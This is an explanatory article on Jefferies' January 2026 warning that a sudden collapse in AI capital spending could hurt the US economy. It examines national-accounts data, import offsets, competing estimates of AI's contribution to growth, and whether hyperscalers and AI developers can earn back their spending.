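# Jefferies' January 2026 warning that a collapse in AI investment could hurt the US economy

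## What Jefferies said in January 2026

In January 2026 the American investment bank Jefferies warned that a sudden collapse in AI spending could hurt the US economy. Technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and the chips in them. Jefferies calculated that this investment had added more to US growth in 2025 than anything except household consumption, and the bank doubted that the companies would earn the money back.

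Jefferies wrote the report for its clients and did not make it public. Outsiders know it mainly through an article that the Indian news agency ANI distributed on 9 January, which Editorji reprinted unaltered as *AI investment collapse could make US economy vulnerable*. ANI quotes one sentence, in which Jefferies says "the macro vulnerability to a sudden collapse in AI capex is clear" because this spending was the main driver of growth after consumption in the national accounts. The rest of the article is paraphrase. Open Magazine's *AI Investment Collapse Could Expose US Economy to Shock* is based on ANI's article but uses stronger language. Its closing line, that the risks of a slowdown "become systemic", has no equivalent in ANI's text and is probably the magazine's own.

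Capital expenditure, or "capex", is the money a company spends on things it will use for years, such as buildings and machines, rather than on wages or electricity. AI capex goes mainly on data centres, chips and network equipment. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres and cloud-computing services. Jefferies counts four: Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

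### The growth figures

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of everything a country produces in a given period. Real GDP leaves out changes in prices, so it rises only when the country produces more. In the United States a federal agency, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, publishes the figures in the national accounts, which sort output by who buys it:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

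Consumption is what households buy. Investment covers new homes and other new buildings, equipment, software, and changes in the stock of unsold goods. Fixed investment leaves out the unsold goods. Imports are subtracted because the other categories include things made abroad. A server from Taiwan adds to US investment when an American company installs it, and the same amount is then subtracted as an import.

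Jefferies used data for the first three quarters of 2025, the latest it had. It grouped private investment in information-processing equipment, software and data-centre construction under the label "AI-related fixed investment" and compared the increase in that total with the increase in GDP.

| | Increase, first three quarters of 2025 | Annualised growth | Share of GDP increase |
|---|---|---|---|
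| Real GDP | $438 billion | 2.5% | 100% |
| Household consumption | $268 billion | 2.2% | 61% |
| AI-related fixed investment | $193 billion | 19.8% | 44% |

An annualised rate is the growth a full year would show if a shorter period's pace continued. Three quarters of growth at an annualised 2.5% come to about 1.9%. The dollar amounts are also annual, because US statisticians report each quarter's output at a yearly rate. The $438 billion is the rise in that rate.

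The two shares add up to 105%, so everything else in GDP combined must have subtracted about $23 billion. The figure is approximate because price-adjusted categories do not sum exactly. The remainder includes other business investment, housing, government and trade, where imported AI hardware is subtracted.

If $438 billion was about 1.9% of GDP, the economy was a little over $23 trillion. The same figures imply consumption of around $16 trillion and AI-related investment of around $1.3 trillion, or 6% of GDP. AI-related investment still accounted for 44% of GDP growth, because it was growing nine times as fast as consumption.

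The $1.3 trillion is also far more than the hyperscalers spend. Goldman Sachs put their capital spending at roughly $400 billion in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Jefferies' category includes all the office laptops and payroll software that American businesses buy, whether or not they are related to AI. Economists disagree about how much such investment has contributed to growth. J.P. Morgan's *Smothering Heights* (2026) credited technology investment with 40% to 45% of growth over three quarters, while an analyst at Pantheon Macroeconomics told Fortune (2026) that AI-related sectors had contributed 0.3 percentage points of the 2.5% growth.

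### From doubtful returns to a weaker economy

ANI's article gives Jefferies' points in a loose order. Put in sequence, they make an argument of five steps.

1. AI capex was the largest source of US growth in 2025 after household consumption.
2. The hyperscalers may not be able to turn the spending into enough revenue. Forecasts had the four of them spending $480 billion on AI in 2026, and Jefferies called their ability to earn it back a key issue for the US stock market at the start of the year.
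3. Investors would probably begin to question the returns by the middle of 2026. Jefferies saw the first signs in late 2025, when investors were looking harder at companies that borrowed to pay for AI capex instead of using their own cash.
4. Doubts about returns would lead to fears that the industry had built too many data centres. Those fears would reach whoever had financed the construction. They would also reach energy companies, whose shares had risen in 2025 because investors expected data centres to need much more electricity.
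5. If AI capex then collapsed, the economy would lose a main source of its growth.

The first step is a calculation that anyone can repeat from published data. The second is a judgement, which others shared that week. Goldman Sachs told its clients that the big technology companies had been comfortable with their spending because their profits were two or three times what they invested, and that this might not last. By Goldman's figures, their capital spending had grown 70% in 2025, and they had begun to pay for much of the increase with debt. The companies need more profit to justify their spending and debt as both grow.

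Jefferies expected investors to start asking hard questions in June 2026, and this third step is the only one with a date. ANI's account gives no date for a fall in spending and no estimate of how likely one was. The companies could keep building even if investors did start asking those questions then.

This points to a gap between the fourth and fifth steps. ANI never explains how worried investors would cause a sudden stop. If a company relies on borrowing, lenders can halt construction by refusing the next loan. But a company whose profits are twice its capex can keep spending without money from investors. It would stop only if its own managers lost faith in the spending, or decided that a falling share price was worse than losing their lead in AI. Jefferies' attention to the borrowers suggests that it expected trouble to start with them, but all $480 billion was to come from four of the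 most profitable companies in the world.

Jefferies expected AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to arrive eventually and have large commercial effects. But it objected that the companies had already made huge investments before those effects appeared.

Jefferies also thought a bust could have some benefit. Over-building could make inference (running a trained AI model to answer users) much cheaper, and low prices could then create new demand. The precedent is the dotcom bust of the early 2000s. Telecoms companies had laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed, the price of broadband collapsed, and cheap connections helped online shopping grow.

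Jefferies' other claim weakens the first. It estimates that an AI chip stays useful for perhaps three to four years, compared with roughly 25 years for fibre-optic cable. Cable from 2000 could sit idle for a decade and still carry traffic, but most chips bought in 2026 would be obsolete by 2030, so a surplus would be worth something only if demand caught up quickly. Jefferies concluded that the AI boom is more fragile than the fibre-optic boom was. ANI's account doesn't mention that a short life also has an advantage, because a glut of chips clears within a few years and companies that still want the computing power then have to buy again.

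### Christopher Wood and Jefferies' clients

ANI does not name the author. The most likely author is Christopher Wood, Jefferies' global head of equity strategy, who works from Hong Kong and had been making much the same argument for months. Wood was a journalist at *The Economist* from 1984 to 1994 and ran its New York and Tokyo bureaus, according to a podcast page on Audioboom. He has published a weekly investment letter, *GREED & fear*, since July 1996, according to Jefferies' website.

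Wood's warnings get attention because of his record. Austin (2025), in *Jefferies’ Chris Wood called Japan’s crash and the U.S. housing bubble*, credits him with spotting the dotcom boom, Japan's credit bubble and the US housing bubble before many of his contemporaries, but gives no dates for these calls. Stokes (2008), in *The Best of the East*, mentions a book by Wood about the events that led to Japan's collapse, but places it around 1992, more than two years after Tokyo share prices had peaked. The book explains the crash and is not evidence that he forecast it, though he may well have warned of it earlier in his journalism. His weekly letter began in 1996 and had run to some 1,500 issues by January 2026, and three good calls are hard to judge without knowing how many of those issues predicted trouble that never came. *This is nuts. When's the crash?*, by ftav on the *Financial Times*'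 markets blog, more drily describes Wood as having long offered clients "a sum of all fears".

On 18 November 2025, at a conference in Kuala Lumpur, Wood warned of an "AI capex arms race". He said it began in 2023, when Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, alarmed the other large technology companies. According to Austin's report of the speech, Wood said that nearly all the profit so far had gone to the suppliers of chips and data centres, and that it was "completely unclear" to him who would make money from using them. He said companies that had once earned high profits from few physical assets were becoming owners of expensive equipment and now competing with one another in the same business. He considered an overinvestment bust almost inevitable but did not claim to know when it would come.

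Wood had sold his shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, because of this view. He thought the price could still rise, but after a fivefold gain it already reflected expectations of extraordinary results. He had moved his AI investments to China. He thought companies there were putting the technology to more practical use, and that China's lead in energy was stronger than the US lead in computing.

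The January report adds the GDP calculation and the mid-2026 date to what was in the speech. Several things suggest that Wood wrote the report. The Tribune's *Investor concerns over AI Capex returns may grow* shows that when ANI covered another "report by Jefferies" five weeks later, it quoted *GREED & fear*. Unofficial notes on Wood's letter of 22 January, *The Appetite For Memory* (2026), list the same three kinds of AI-related investment and the same $480 billion forecast. On 24 February, in almost the same words as the fourth step of the January argument, he told an audience in New Delhi that doubts about returns would lead to concern about excess data-centre capacity, and then about those who had paid for it. Still, no source confirms that he wrote the January text, and Jefferies employs many other analysts.

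Whoever wrote the warning was writing for investors. Jefferies is an investment bank, and its research goes to fund managers and other professional investors, who use it to decide what to buy and sell. They pay for it directly or through commissions on their trades. Wood's version of the argument included a recommendation for them. Rediff's *India Is A Reverse AI Trade Globally* (2026) reports that he told an audience in New Delhi that Indian shares would lag for as long as AI capital spending surged, and could do better than others once it collapsed. His later letters repeated the theme in harsher terms, and in October Shontell's *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning* (2026) summarised his view as "massive U.S. capital destruction".

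ANI's account does not define a "sudden collapse" or estimate how far GDP or employment would fall, perhaps because an investor deciding when to sell has little use for such a forecast. The 44% figure is a share of GDP growth, not of GDP, so it does not measure the potential loss either. If AI-related investment had stayed level in 2025 and nothing else had changed, GDP would have grown by about 1.4% instead of 2.5% on Jefferies' accounting, which is a marked slowdown but not a recession. If the investment had instead fallen from its late-2025 level to its level at the end of 2024, the direct loss would have been $193 billion, or about 0.8% of GDP. Both calculations overstate the damage to the extent that the money was spent on imported equipment, because imports would have fallen too. The loss would be larger if spending fell further, or if the damage spread from the technology companies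 to their lenders, shareholders and workers.

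## How much of US growth came from AI investment: the national accounts

The numbers behind Jefferies' 44% are public. *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)* (2025), which the Bureau of Economic Analysis released on 23 December, gives the same increases in GDP and consumption and breaks down the investment. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, business investment in information-processing equipment rose from $530 billion to $628 billion, and investment in software rose from $780 billion to $870 billion, a combined increase of $188 billion. The other $5 billion of Jefferies' $193 billion must be data-centre construction, which the release does not list separately. Dividing $193 billion by the $438 billion increase in GDP gives 44%.

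The release also implies that nearly all of Jefferies' category is equipment and software, and little of it is data-centre construction. At 19.8% a year, the category grew 14.5% over three quarters (1.198 to the power of 0.75 is 1.145). That increase was $193 billion, so the category started at about $1.33 trillion. Equipment and software made up $1.31 trillion of this, which leaves only about $20 billion for data-centre buildings. Advisor Perspectives (2025), an American site for financial advisers, put data-centre construction at around $41 billion a year in July 2025, in current prices and after a year of rapid growth. That was still less than 5% of private construction other than housing.

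### Why the parts add up to more than the whole

Jefferies' shares of US growth for consumption and AI investment add up to 105%. The extra 5 percentage points come from the way statisticians remove inflation; the rest of the economy, after subtracting imports, did not shrink.

The bureau calculates how much the quantity of each category grew from one quarter to the next, links these growth rates into a chain, and states the result in 2017 dollars. But prices in different categories have changed by very different amounts since 2017. In the third quarter of 2025, businesses were spending $766 billion a year on software, which was $870 billion in 2017 dollars because software had become cheaper. GDP was $31.1 trillion at actual prices but only $24.0 trillion in 2017 dollars, because most other things had become more expensive. The conversion raises software spending by 14% and lowers GDP by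 23%, so dividing software by GDP in 2017 dollars makes software's share look almost 50% larger than it is.

In a note under the table with these figures, the Bureau of Economic Analysis warns against using 2017-dollar amounts to measure a category's contribution to growth. It refers readers to another table, which weights each category's growth by what buyers spent on it. The contributions in that table add up to total growth, apart from rounding.

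| Percentage points, annualised | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Sum | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 0.42 | 1.68 | 2.39 | 4.49 | 60% |
| Information-processing equipment | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 1.27 | 17% |
| Software | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 1.06 | 14% |
| Everything else | −2.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 9% |
| Real GDP growth | −0.6 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 7.5 | 100% |

Equipment and software together account for 31% of growth, and data-centre construction would add about one percentage point. So Jefferies' 44% should have been about 32%, before allowing for imports. The rest of the economy added 9% of the growth instead of subtracting 5%. The bureau also publishes the amount by which the 2017-dollar categories fail to add up to the total. This amount changed by $98 billion over the three quarters, about four times the $23 billion that the rest of the economy had seemed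 to lose.

The Harvard economist Jason Furman had made a similar point in the autumn of 2025, when he calculated that equipment and software, only 4% of GDP, had produced 92% of growth in the first half of the year. Without them, Fortune (2025) reported, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of just 0.1%. The 2017-dollar amounts in the December release give about the same share, $169 billion out of $185 billion. The bureau's figures for contributions to growth give 66%, which is still a large share but well below the widely reported 92%. By those figures, the economy would have grown a little over 0.5% a year without the two categories.

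The estimate depends as much on the quarters chosen as on the method. Equipment and software added 1.3 percentage points to growth in the first quarter, 0.8 in the second and 0.2 in the third. Companies were still increasing their spending in the third quarter, but more slowly, and a contribution to growth measures the increase in spending rather than its level. AI investment could therefore stop contributing to growth by levelling off, without collapsing. It nearly did so in the third quarter, and GDP still grew faster than before because households spent more and exports recovered. One quarter is limited evidence, but it does show that the rest of the economy was growing.

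Part of the first-quarter surge may also have been due more to tariffs than to AI. Imports grew at an annual rate of 38% that quarter as American companies stocked up before new tariffs, and some of them probably bought computers early.

These equipment and software categories added an average of about 0.26 percentage points a year to growth from 2022 to 2024, and 0.78 points in the first three quarters of 2025. If the earlier average is normal, the unusual part is about half a point of the 2.5% growth, or a fifth. This is a rough estimate of AI's contribution, since AI was already raising spending in 2024 and other things may have raised it in 2025, but it is better than attributing all equipment and software spending to AI.

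### What later revisions did to the figures

GDP estimates change as fuller data arrive, and the 2025 figures have changed a lot since Jefferies used them. In January 2026 the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from 4.3% to 4.4%. The larger change came on 30 September, when the bureau published its annual update of the accounts, which covered every quarter from the start of 2021 to the start of 2026, according to its *Information on 2026 Annual Updates*.

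Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that GDP growth was revised from -0.6% to 0.1% for the first quarter of 2025 and from 3.8% to 4.0% for the second. With the January figure of 4.4% for the third quarter, average growth over Jefferies' three quarters rises from 2.5% to about 2.8%, and the increase in GDP rises from $438 billion to roughly $496 billion.

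If the September overhaul left AI-related investment unchanged, its share of growth falls to 39% by Jefferies' method and about 27% by the bureau's. For the first half of the year, the widely cited 92% falls to about 71%, and the bureau's 66% falls to about half. These estimates are provisional because the overhaul also opened the investment figures to revision.

Jefferies' period also ended just before the economy weakened. In March, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) cut its first estimate of growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 by 0.7 points, and the estimate now stands at 0.2%. When growth is that low, percentage shares of it become erratic. An investment category that added 0.2 points would have accounted for all of that quarter's growth. The contribution in percentage points is therefore a safer number to remember than the percentage share.

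### What imports take away

The shares so far do not account for where the equipment came from. The national accounts count imported equipment as investment and then subtract it as an import, so investment in imported equipment such as AI hardware can rise by billions of dollars with little effect on US output.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimates that about 90% of the computers, 80% of the communications equipment and 10% of the construction in the data-centre buildout come from abroad. At those rates, a hypothetical $10 billion data centre with $7 billion of computers, $1 billion of communications equipment and $2 billion of construction would include about $7.3 billion of imports.

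| | Cost | Import share | Imports | US output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | $7.0 billion | 90% | $6.3 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Communications equipment | $1.0 billion | 80% | $0.8 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Construction | $2.0 billion | 10% | $0.2 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Total | $10.0 billion | 73% | $7.3 billion | $2.7 billion |

Investment rises by $10 billion, imports rise by $7.3 billion, and GDP rises by $2.7 billion. Two-thirds of the GDP gain comes from the building, which accounts for a fifth of the spending. The result doesn't depend much on the split between the building and the computers. *Financing the AI boom*, a bulletin by Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, uses a rule of thumb that the building makes up a quarter of the cost. If the extra half billion came out of spending on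 computers, GDP would rise by $3.1 billion. Furman thinks the true import share may be even higher than he assumes, which would make the GDP gain smaller.

The same calculation gives a rough estimate of the damage from a collapse. Jefferies forecast that the four hyperscalers would spend $480 billion in 2026. If all of that was meant for US data centres with this mix, and all of it stopped, the direct loss of US output would be about $130 billion, or 0.4% of GDP. Much of the rest of the loss would fall on Taiwan and other suppliers. The estimate excludes any knock-on effects that might follow, such as laid-off builders spending less.

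A columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2026) estimated in June that $1.8 trillion of planned AI infrastructure would add $5 trillion to GDP over time, but withdrew the figure a month later. The columnist had relied on an engineering society's estimate that each dollar of infrastructure yields about three dollars over a decade. That estimate was for roads, bridges and water systems, which Americans build almost entirely from domestic materials, whereas many of the servers, memory and advanced chips used for AI come from Taiwan. The columnist credited Goldman Sachs with making this argument most sharply.

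Trade figures suggest that much of the AI investment has gone to imported equipment. The investment manager PIMCO calculates that US imports of servers and chips have risen by $180 billion since 2023, while spending on data-centre buildings has risen by about $16 billion. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that Michael Waugh of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis found that AI-related products made up 23% of all US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023.

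A chart in the economist Menzie Chinn's *An AI Boom Reversal* (Econbrowser, 2026) compares how much investment in computers and software added to growth each quarter with how much imports of computers, their accessories and semiconductors subtracted. Chinn concludes that imports cancel the investment "to a large extent". The chart leaves out data-centre construction, but Chinn says including it would not change the conclusion. The chart may subtract slightly too much, because it counts all these imports against business investment, although some of the computers go to households and some of the chips go into other products. In the third quarter of 2025, for example, consumers bought more computing equipment, according to the bureau's December release.

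Software spending has far fewer imports to subtract, because most of the cost is the pay of programmers, many of whom work in the United States. The accounts count software as investment when a business buys a program, commissions one or has its own staff write one. If businesses cut software spending by $10 billion, most of that would be lost US output, compared with $2.7 billion for the data centre. Software supplied $90 billion of Jefferies' $193 billion total.

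Software is also the part least connected to AI, though the connection is growing. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that companies making AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. But a bank would still need its accounting software if Microsoft stopped building data centres. Within Jefferies' category, the mostly foreign-made part is more exposed to an AI bust than the part made in the US.

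To adjust Jefferies' figure for imports, suppose that 80% to 90% of the extra information-processing equipment in the first three quarters of 2025 was imported, along with 10% of the construction and none of the software. On the figures Jefferies had, the three categories then account for 17% to 19% of growth, or between 0.4 and 0.5 points of the 2.5%. Software makes up about four-fifths of that, while equipment and construction together add about a tenth of a point a year at most. The result is approximate because Furman's import share is for computers, and the equipment category includes other things. But the import share would have to be very different to bring the result close to 44%.

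### Why the published estimates disagree

Economists have published estimates that range from nothing to almost all of US growth. Most of them are measuring different things.

| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Imports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferies | First three quarters of 2025 | Information-processing equipment, software, data-centre construction | Not subtracted | 44% of growth |
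| Furman, in Fortune | First half of 2025 | Information-processing equipment and software | Not subtracted | 92% of growth |
| Aldasoro and colleagues, narrow | Three years from 2022 | Data centres and chip factories | Not subtracted | 0.4 points a year |
| Aldasoro and colleagues, broad | Recent quarters, as of January 2026 | All IT equipment and software, data centres, chip factories | Not subtracted | Almost half of growth |
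| PIMCO | 2025 | AI-related activity | Subtracted | About 0.5 points |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | AI investment | Subtracted | "Basically zero" |
| Federal Reserve Board economists, in Axios | First quarter of 2026 | Software, data centres, power infrastructure, computing equipment | Apparently subtracted | 0.73 of 2.1 points |
| Caldwell (2026), in *Could an AI Spending Crunch Cause a Recession?* | First three quarters of 2026 | Technology-related investment | Not subtracted | 1.1 of 2.3 points |
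| Chinn, in Econbrowser | Quarter by quarter | Computers and software | Subtracted | Imports offset much of the gain |

The widest gaps between the estimates come from how they treat imports. PIMCO reckons that AI could have added a full percentage point to growth in 2025 if the servers had been made in the US, but halves that figure because they were imported. Goldman's "basically zero" and Jefferies' 44% are compatible. Hardware and buildings add almost nothing once imports are subtracted, but Jefferies leaves imports in and adds software. The BIS bulletin notes in a footnote that its figures may overstate the contribution because some data-centre equipment comes from abroad.

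The BIS's two results depend heavily on which categories of investment are counted. Its narrow measure includes chip factories, which the government was subsidising under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 partly to reduce reliance on foreign suppliers. Those factories make chips for many uses and would not immediately be idled if a hyperscaler stopped buying servers. The broad measure is closer to Jefferies' and gives a similar result. By that measure, IT investment reached 5% of GDP in 2025, more than at the peak of the dotcom boom.

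In *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Rubinton and Patro (2026) count research and development as well as hardware, software and data centres. On the December figures, adding all business research would raise the share of growth for the first three quarters of 2025 from 31% to 36%, though much of that research is on drugs, cars and other products unrelated to AI.

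Other estimates compare spending with its past trend instead of with the previous quarter. S&P Global estimated that GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was about half a percentage point larger than it would have been if spending on data centres, power construction, equipment, software and research had kept growing at its 2011–2022 pace. Unlike Jefferies' method, this one excludes the ordinary growth of technology spending, so it comes closer to measuring the boom itself. However, it assumes that AI caused all spending above the trend.

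The Federal Reserve Board estimate is one of the more useful, because it is recent and comes with an import figure. Paul Soto, Mason Thieu and Jeffrey Allen made it for *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note on public data about the buildout. They found that net imports of computers and related parts alone subtracted 0.45 points from growth in the first quarter of 2026. Axios describes the 0.73-point contribution as already reduced by imports. If that is right, the contribution would have been about 1.2 points had the computers been made in the US. If 0.73 is instead the gross figure, only about 0.3 points remain after subtracting those imports. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) has since raised growth for that quarter to 2.5%, which lowers the share of growth that either figure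 represents.

The figure of 1.1 points for 2026 from Caldwell, at the investment-research company Morningstar, is best compared with Jefferies' 44%. Both figures come from splitting growth by type of spending, with imports counted separately. They suggest that technology investment was at least as prominent in growth in 2026 as in 2025, but they don't show that the United States produced half of its growth by building data centres.

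In most estimates that subtract imports, AI investment contributed about half a percentage point or less to US growth in 2025. Half a point is a reasonable central figure, though most of it is probably software.

### Would there have been a recession without AI?

Several economists have gone further than Jefferies and argued that the United States would have been in a recession without AI investment. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of real estate at Columbia Business School, said, "We’d basically be in a recession right now without data centers." According to the school's summary of his paper, AI infrastructure was driving nearly all US growth by late 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Deutsche Bank told its clients much the same.

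These remarks reflected a real weakness in investment outside AI. The consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics pointed out, also in Fortune, that private fixed investment was rising "only due to AI-related spending". The national accounts support this. Quarterly growth rates for the first three quarters of 2025 sum to 7.5 points, of which private fixed investment contributed 2.17. Equipment and software alone added 2.33, but investment in housing and commercial buildings fell in every quarter. Investment is less than a fifth of the economy, though, so a fall in non-AI investment does not by itself mean a recession.

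Subtracting the investment from GDP growth does not produce a recession either, by the common rule of thumb of two successive quarters of falling GDP. Without equipment and software, the revised 2025 figures show the economy shrinking at an annual rate of 1.2% in the first quarter, then growing at about 3.2% in the second and 4.2% in the third. The fourth quarter, when total growth was 0.2%, could well turn negative, but subtracting the Federal Reserve economists' 0.73 points from the first quarter of 2026 still leaves growth of 1.8%. On Caldwell's figures, growth in 2026 without technology investment would have been a slow 1.2%. All these numbers would be higher if they allowed for the fact that imports would also have been lower without the investment.

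Even this subtraction doesn't show how much the economy would have grown without AI investment. A contribution to growth measures how much of actual growth came from one type of spending. Estimating what would have happened if companies had not spent the money also requires estimating how the workers, savings and electricity would have been used instead.

Without the AI boom, some of the electricians and builders would have worked on other projects. The hyperscalers would have borrowed less. Less demand for loans and less pressure on prices would probably have meant lower interest rates, which help people who want to build houses. Households and factories would have paid less for electricity. Furman made this objection to his own 92% figure when he published it. Fortune reports his very rough guess that lower interest rates and electricity prices might have made up for about half of what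 the AI boom contributed.

By late 2026 there was some evidence that AI investment was crowding out other investment. Furman calculates that private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, adjusted for construction costs, spending fell by 22% on factories and by 13% each on offices and warehouses. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, blames data centres for squeezing out home building, which shrank at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter. Caldwell cites the interest rate on ten-year government debt, which rose by 1.2 percentage points from the start of 2026 to early October, then fell by about 0.4 points as investors began to expect less AI spending.

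AI did not cause all of that decline. The office market has been weak since the pandemic, and the factory figures partly reflect the end of a wave of subsidised chip-plant construction. If AI explains only a little of the weakness elsewhere, less of that other investment would have recovered without it, and simply subtracting AI investment from growth is more accurate. The size of the offset depends on how close the economy is to full capacity. When few workers are idle, data centres have to take electricians from other projects. In a slump, they can hire people who would otherwise be out of work, so losing AI investment would reduce GDP by nearly the full amount. Furman says the boom arrived when the economy was already at full employment, which suggests a large offset. In his simulation, which accounts for imports and interest rates, the buildout raises GDP by only about 0.3%.

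A collapse in AI investment could also reduce growth by more than the investment itself contributes, because the accounts record some of its effects as consumption. These include what data-centre workers spend from their wages and what shareholders spend because AI has made them richer. The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* estimates that AI investment and this extra consumption together add more than a percentage point to growth. The institute, a left-leaning think tank, regards the import share as an open question and thinks the effect through the stock market matters more.

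Van Nieuwerburgh imagines an economy in which the boom never happened, so builders and lenders would have had years to find other work, whereas Jefferies warned of a sudden stop. Interest rates can fall within days, but a housing project needs land, permits and finance before it can employ anyone, so little would replace the lost construction for the first few quarters. Spending on imports, by contrast, would fall almost immediately, because cancelling an order for servers also cancels the import.

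## Whether the spending can pay for itself: company accounts and the life of chips

In the second step of its argument, Jefferies doubted that the hyperscalers could "monetise" their AI capex. To do so, they need enough revenue from a data centre to pay for the electricity and staff that run it, replace the equipment as it wears out, and give investors a return.

Take a data centre that costs $100 billion. By Van Nieuwerburgh's breakdown, which Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, cite, about a third of that goes on the building and its power supply and two-thirds on chips and other equipment. Suppose the building lasts 20 years, the equipment lasts five, and investors want 10% a year. The level yearly payment that returns their money with interest is

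payment = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where r is the return and n is the number of years. The building needs $3.9 billion a year and the equipment $17.6 billion. Customers would have to pay about $21.5 billion a year, plus whatever the data centre costs to run.

### What AI earned in 2026

Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose 48%, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. But some of Google's gains from AI may come at the expense of its search business. Growth in search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, and investors worried that people were asking chatbots instead.

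Cloud companies rent out computing power, and two of their largest customers are the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI. The developers' accounts are more direct evidence of whether the spending can pay for itself, because their revenue comes from people and businesses that use AI.

| | Anthropic, Q2 | Anthropic, Q3 | OpenAI, Q2 | OpenAI, Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
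| Adjusted operating result | $2.2 billion | $2.6 billion | −$10.1 billion | −$10.9 billion |
| Adjusted margin | 19% | 15% | −150% | −109% |

The adjusted results leave out share-based pay. Anthropic's official accounts show an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company mainly blamed computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts. The company also spent $2 billion matching employees' donations to charity, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The fall in the adjusted margin is more worrying than the loss. Price cuts and discounts alone reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

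Anthropic's much larger net loss, $104 billion over nine months, is a poor measure of how the business is doing. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of the loss to an accounting adjustment on financing agreements.

OpenAI is in a far weaker position. It spent more than two dollars for every dollar it took in. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports $2.6 billion of share-based pay, and including it would bring the company's loss to $13.5 billion. In October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026).

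Anthropic's figures are better news for the hyperscalers than they look. The company buys most of its computing power from firms that own data centres, and the price presumably covers the wear on their chips and a profit. Anthropic's revenue from customers therefore came close to covering the whole cost of the service, including research on new models, while OpenAI's fell far short.

Adding the developers' revenue to the cloud companies' would also count some of the same money twice. *Jefferies警告“2008时刻”*, 龙's account of Wood's October letter on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that Jefferies' technology analysts estimate the two developers supplied about 45% of Google Cloud's revenue and 25% of Azure's in the second quarter of 2026. Some of that money came from investors. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13 billion and costs of $34 billion, and close to half of those costs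 went to Microsoft, according to capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft more than it received from all its own customers. Microsoft counts these payments as ordinary revenue, but they will continue only while investors keep covering OpenAI's losses.

### How much revenue the investment needs

The best-known estimate comes from J.P. Morgan. In *How is AI being monetized?*, Aliaga (2026) says a 10% return on "current AI investments" could require $650 billion of revenue a year, or $35 a month from every iPhone user. However, Tom's Hardware's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend* describes the original report as covering all the investment that companies were expected to make through 2030. The bank put that total at $5.1 trillion, and in June it raised the figure to $5.5 trillion, Fortune (2026) reports. If the required revenue rose in proportion, it would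 be about $700 billion a year.

If J.P. Morgan meant sales, $650 billion is too low. It is less than 13% of the $5.1 trillion investment, so after a 10% return it leaves under 3% a year for replacing worn-out equipment and paying for electricity. It would be enough only if everything lasted 16 years and cost nothing to run. At the $21.5 billion per $100 billion worked out above, the investment needs about $1.1 trillion a year before running costs. J.P. Morgan may have meant profits, or assumed that much of the equipment would last longer.

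A test based on money already spent depends less on forecasts. Wachter and Wachter add up capital spending at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, a database company that has become a large builder of data centres. The five spent $155 billion in 2022, before the AI boom. Their actual spending in 2024 and 2025, plus their forecasts for 2026, comes to about $900 billion more than they would have spent over those three years at the 2022 level. To recover that $900 billion with a 10% return, they would need to earn about $190 billion a year before running costs.

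In the third quarter Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue of $27 billion, or $108 billion a year at that rate, and they have to pay their own staff out of it. That is well short of $190 billion, though the comparison is harsh because many of the chips bought in 2026 were not yet running. The comparison also leaves out the AI services that Microsoft and Google sell themselves, and the money Meta makes from its chips, which it uses largely to improve its own products and advertising and so doesn't report as AI revenue.

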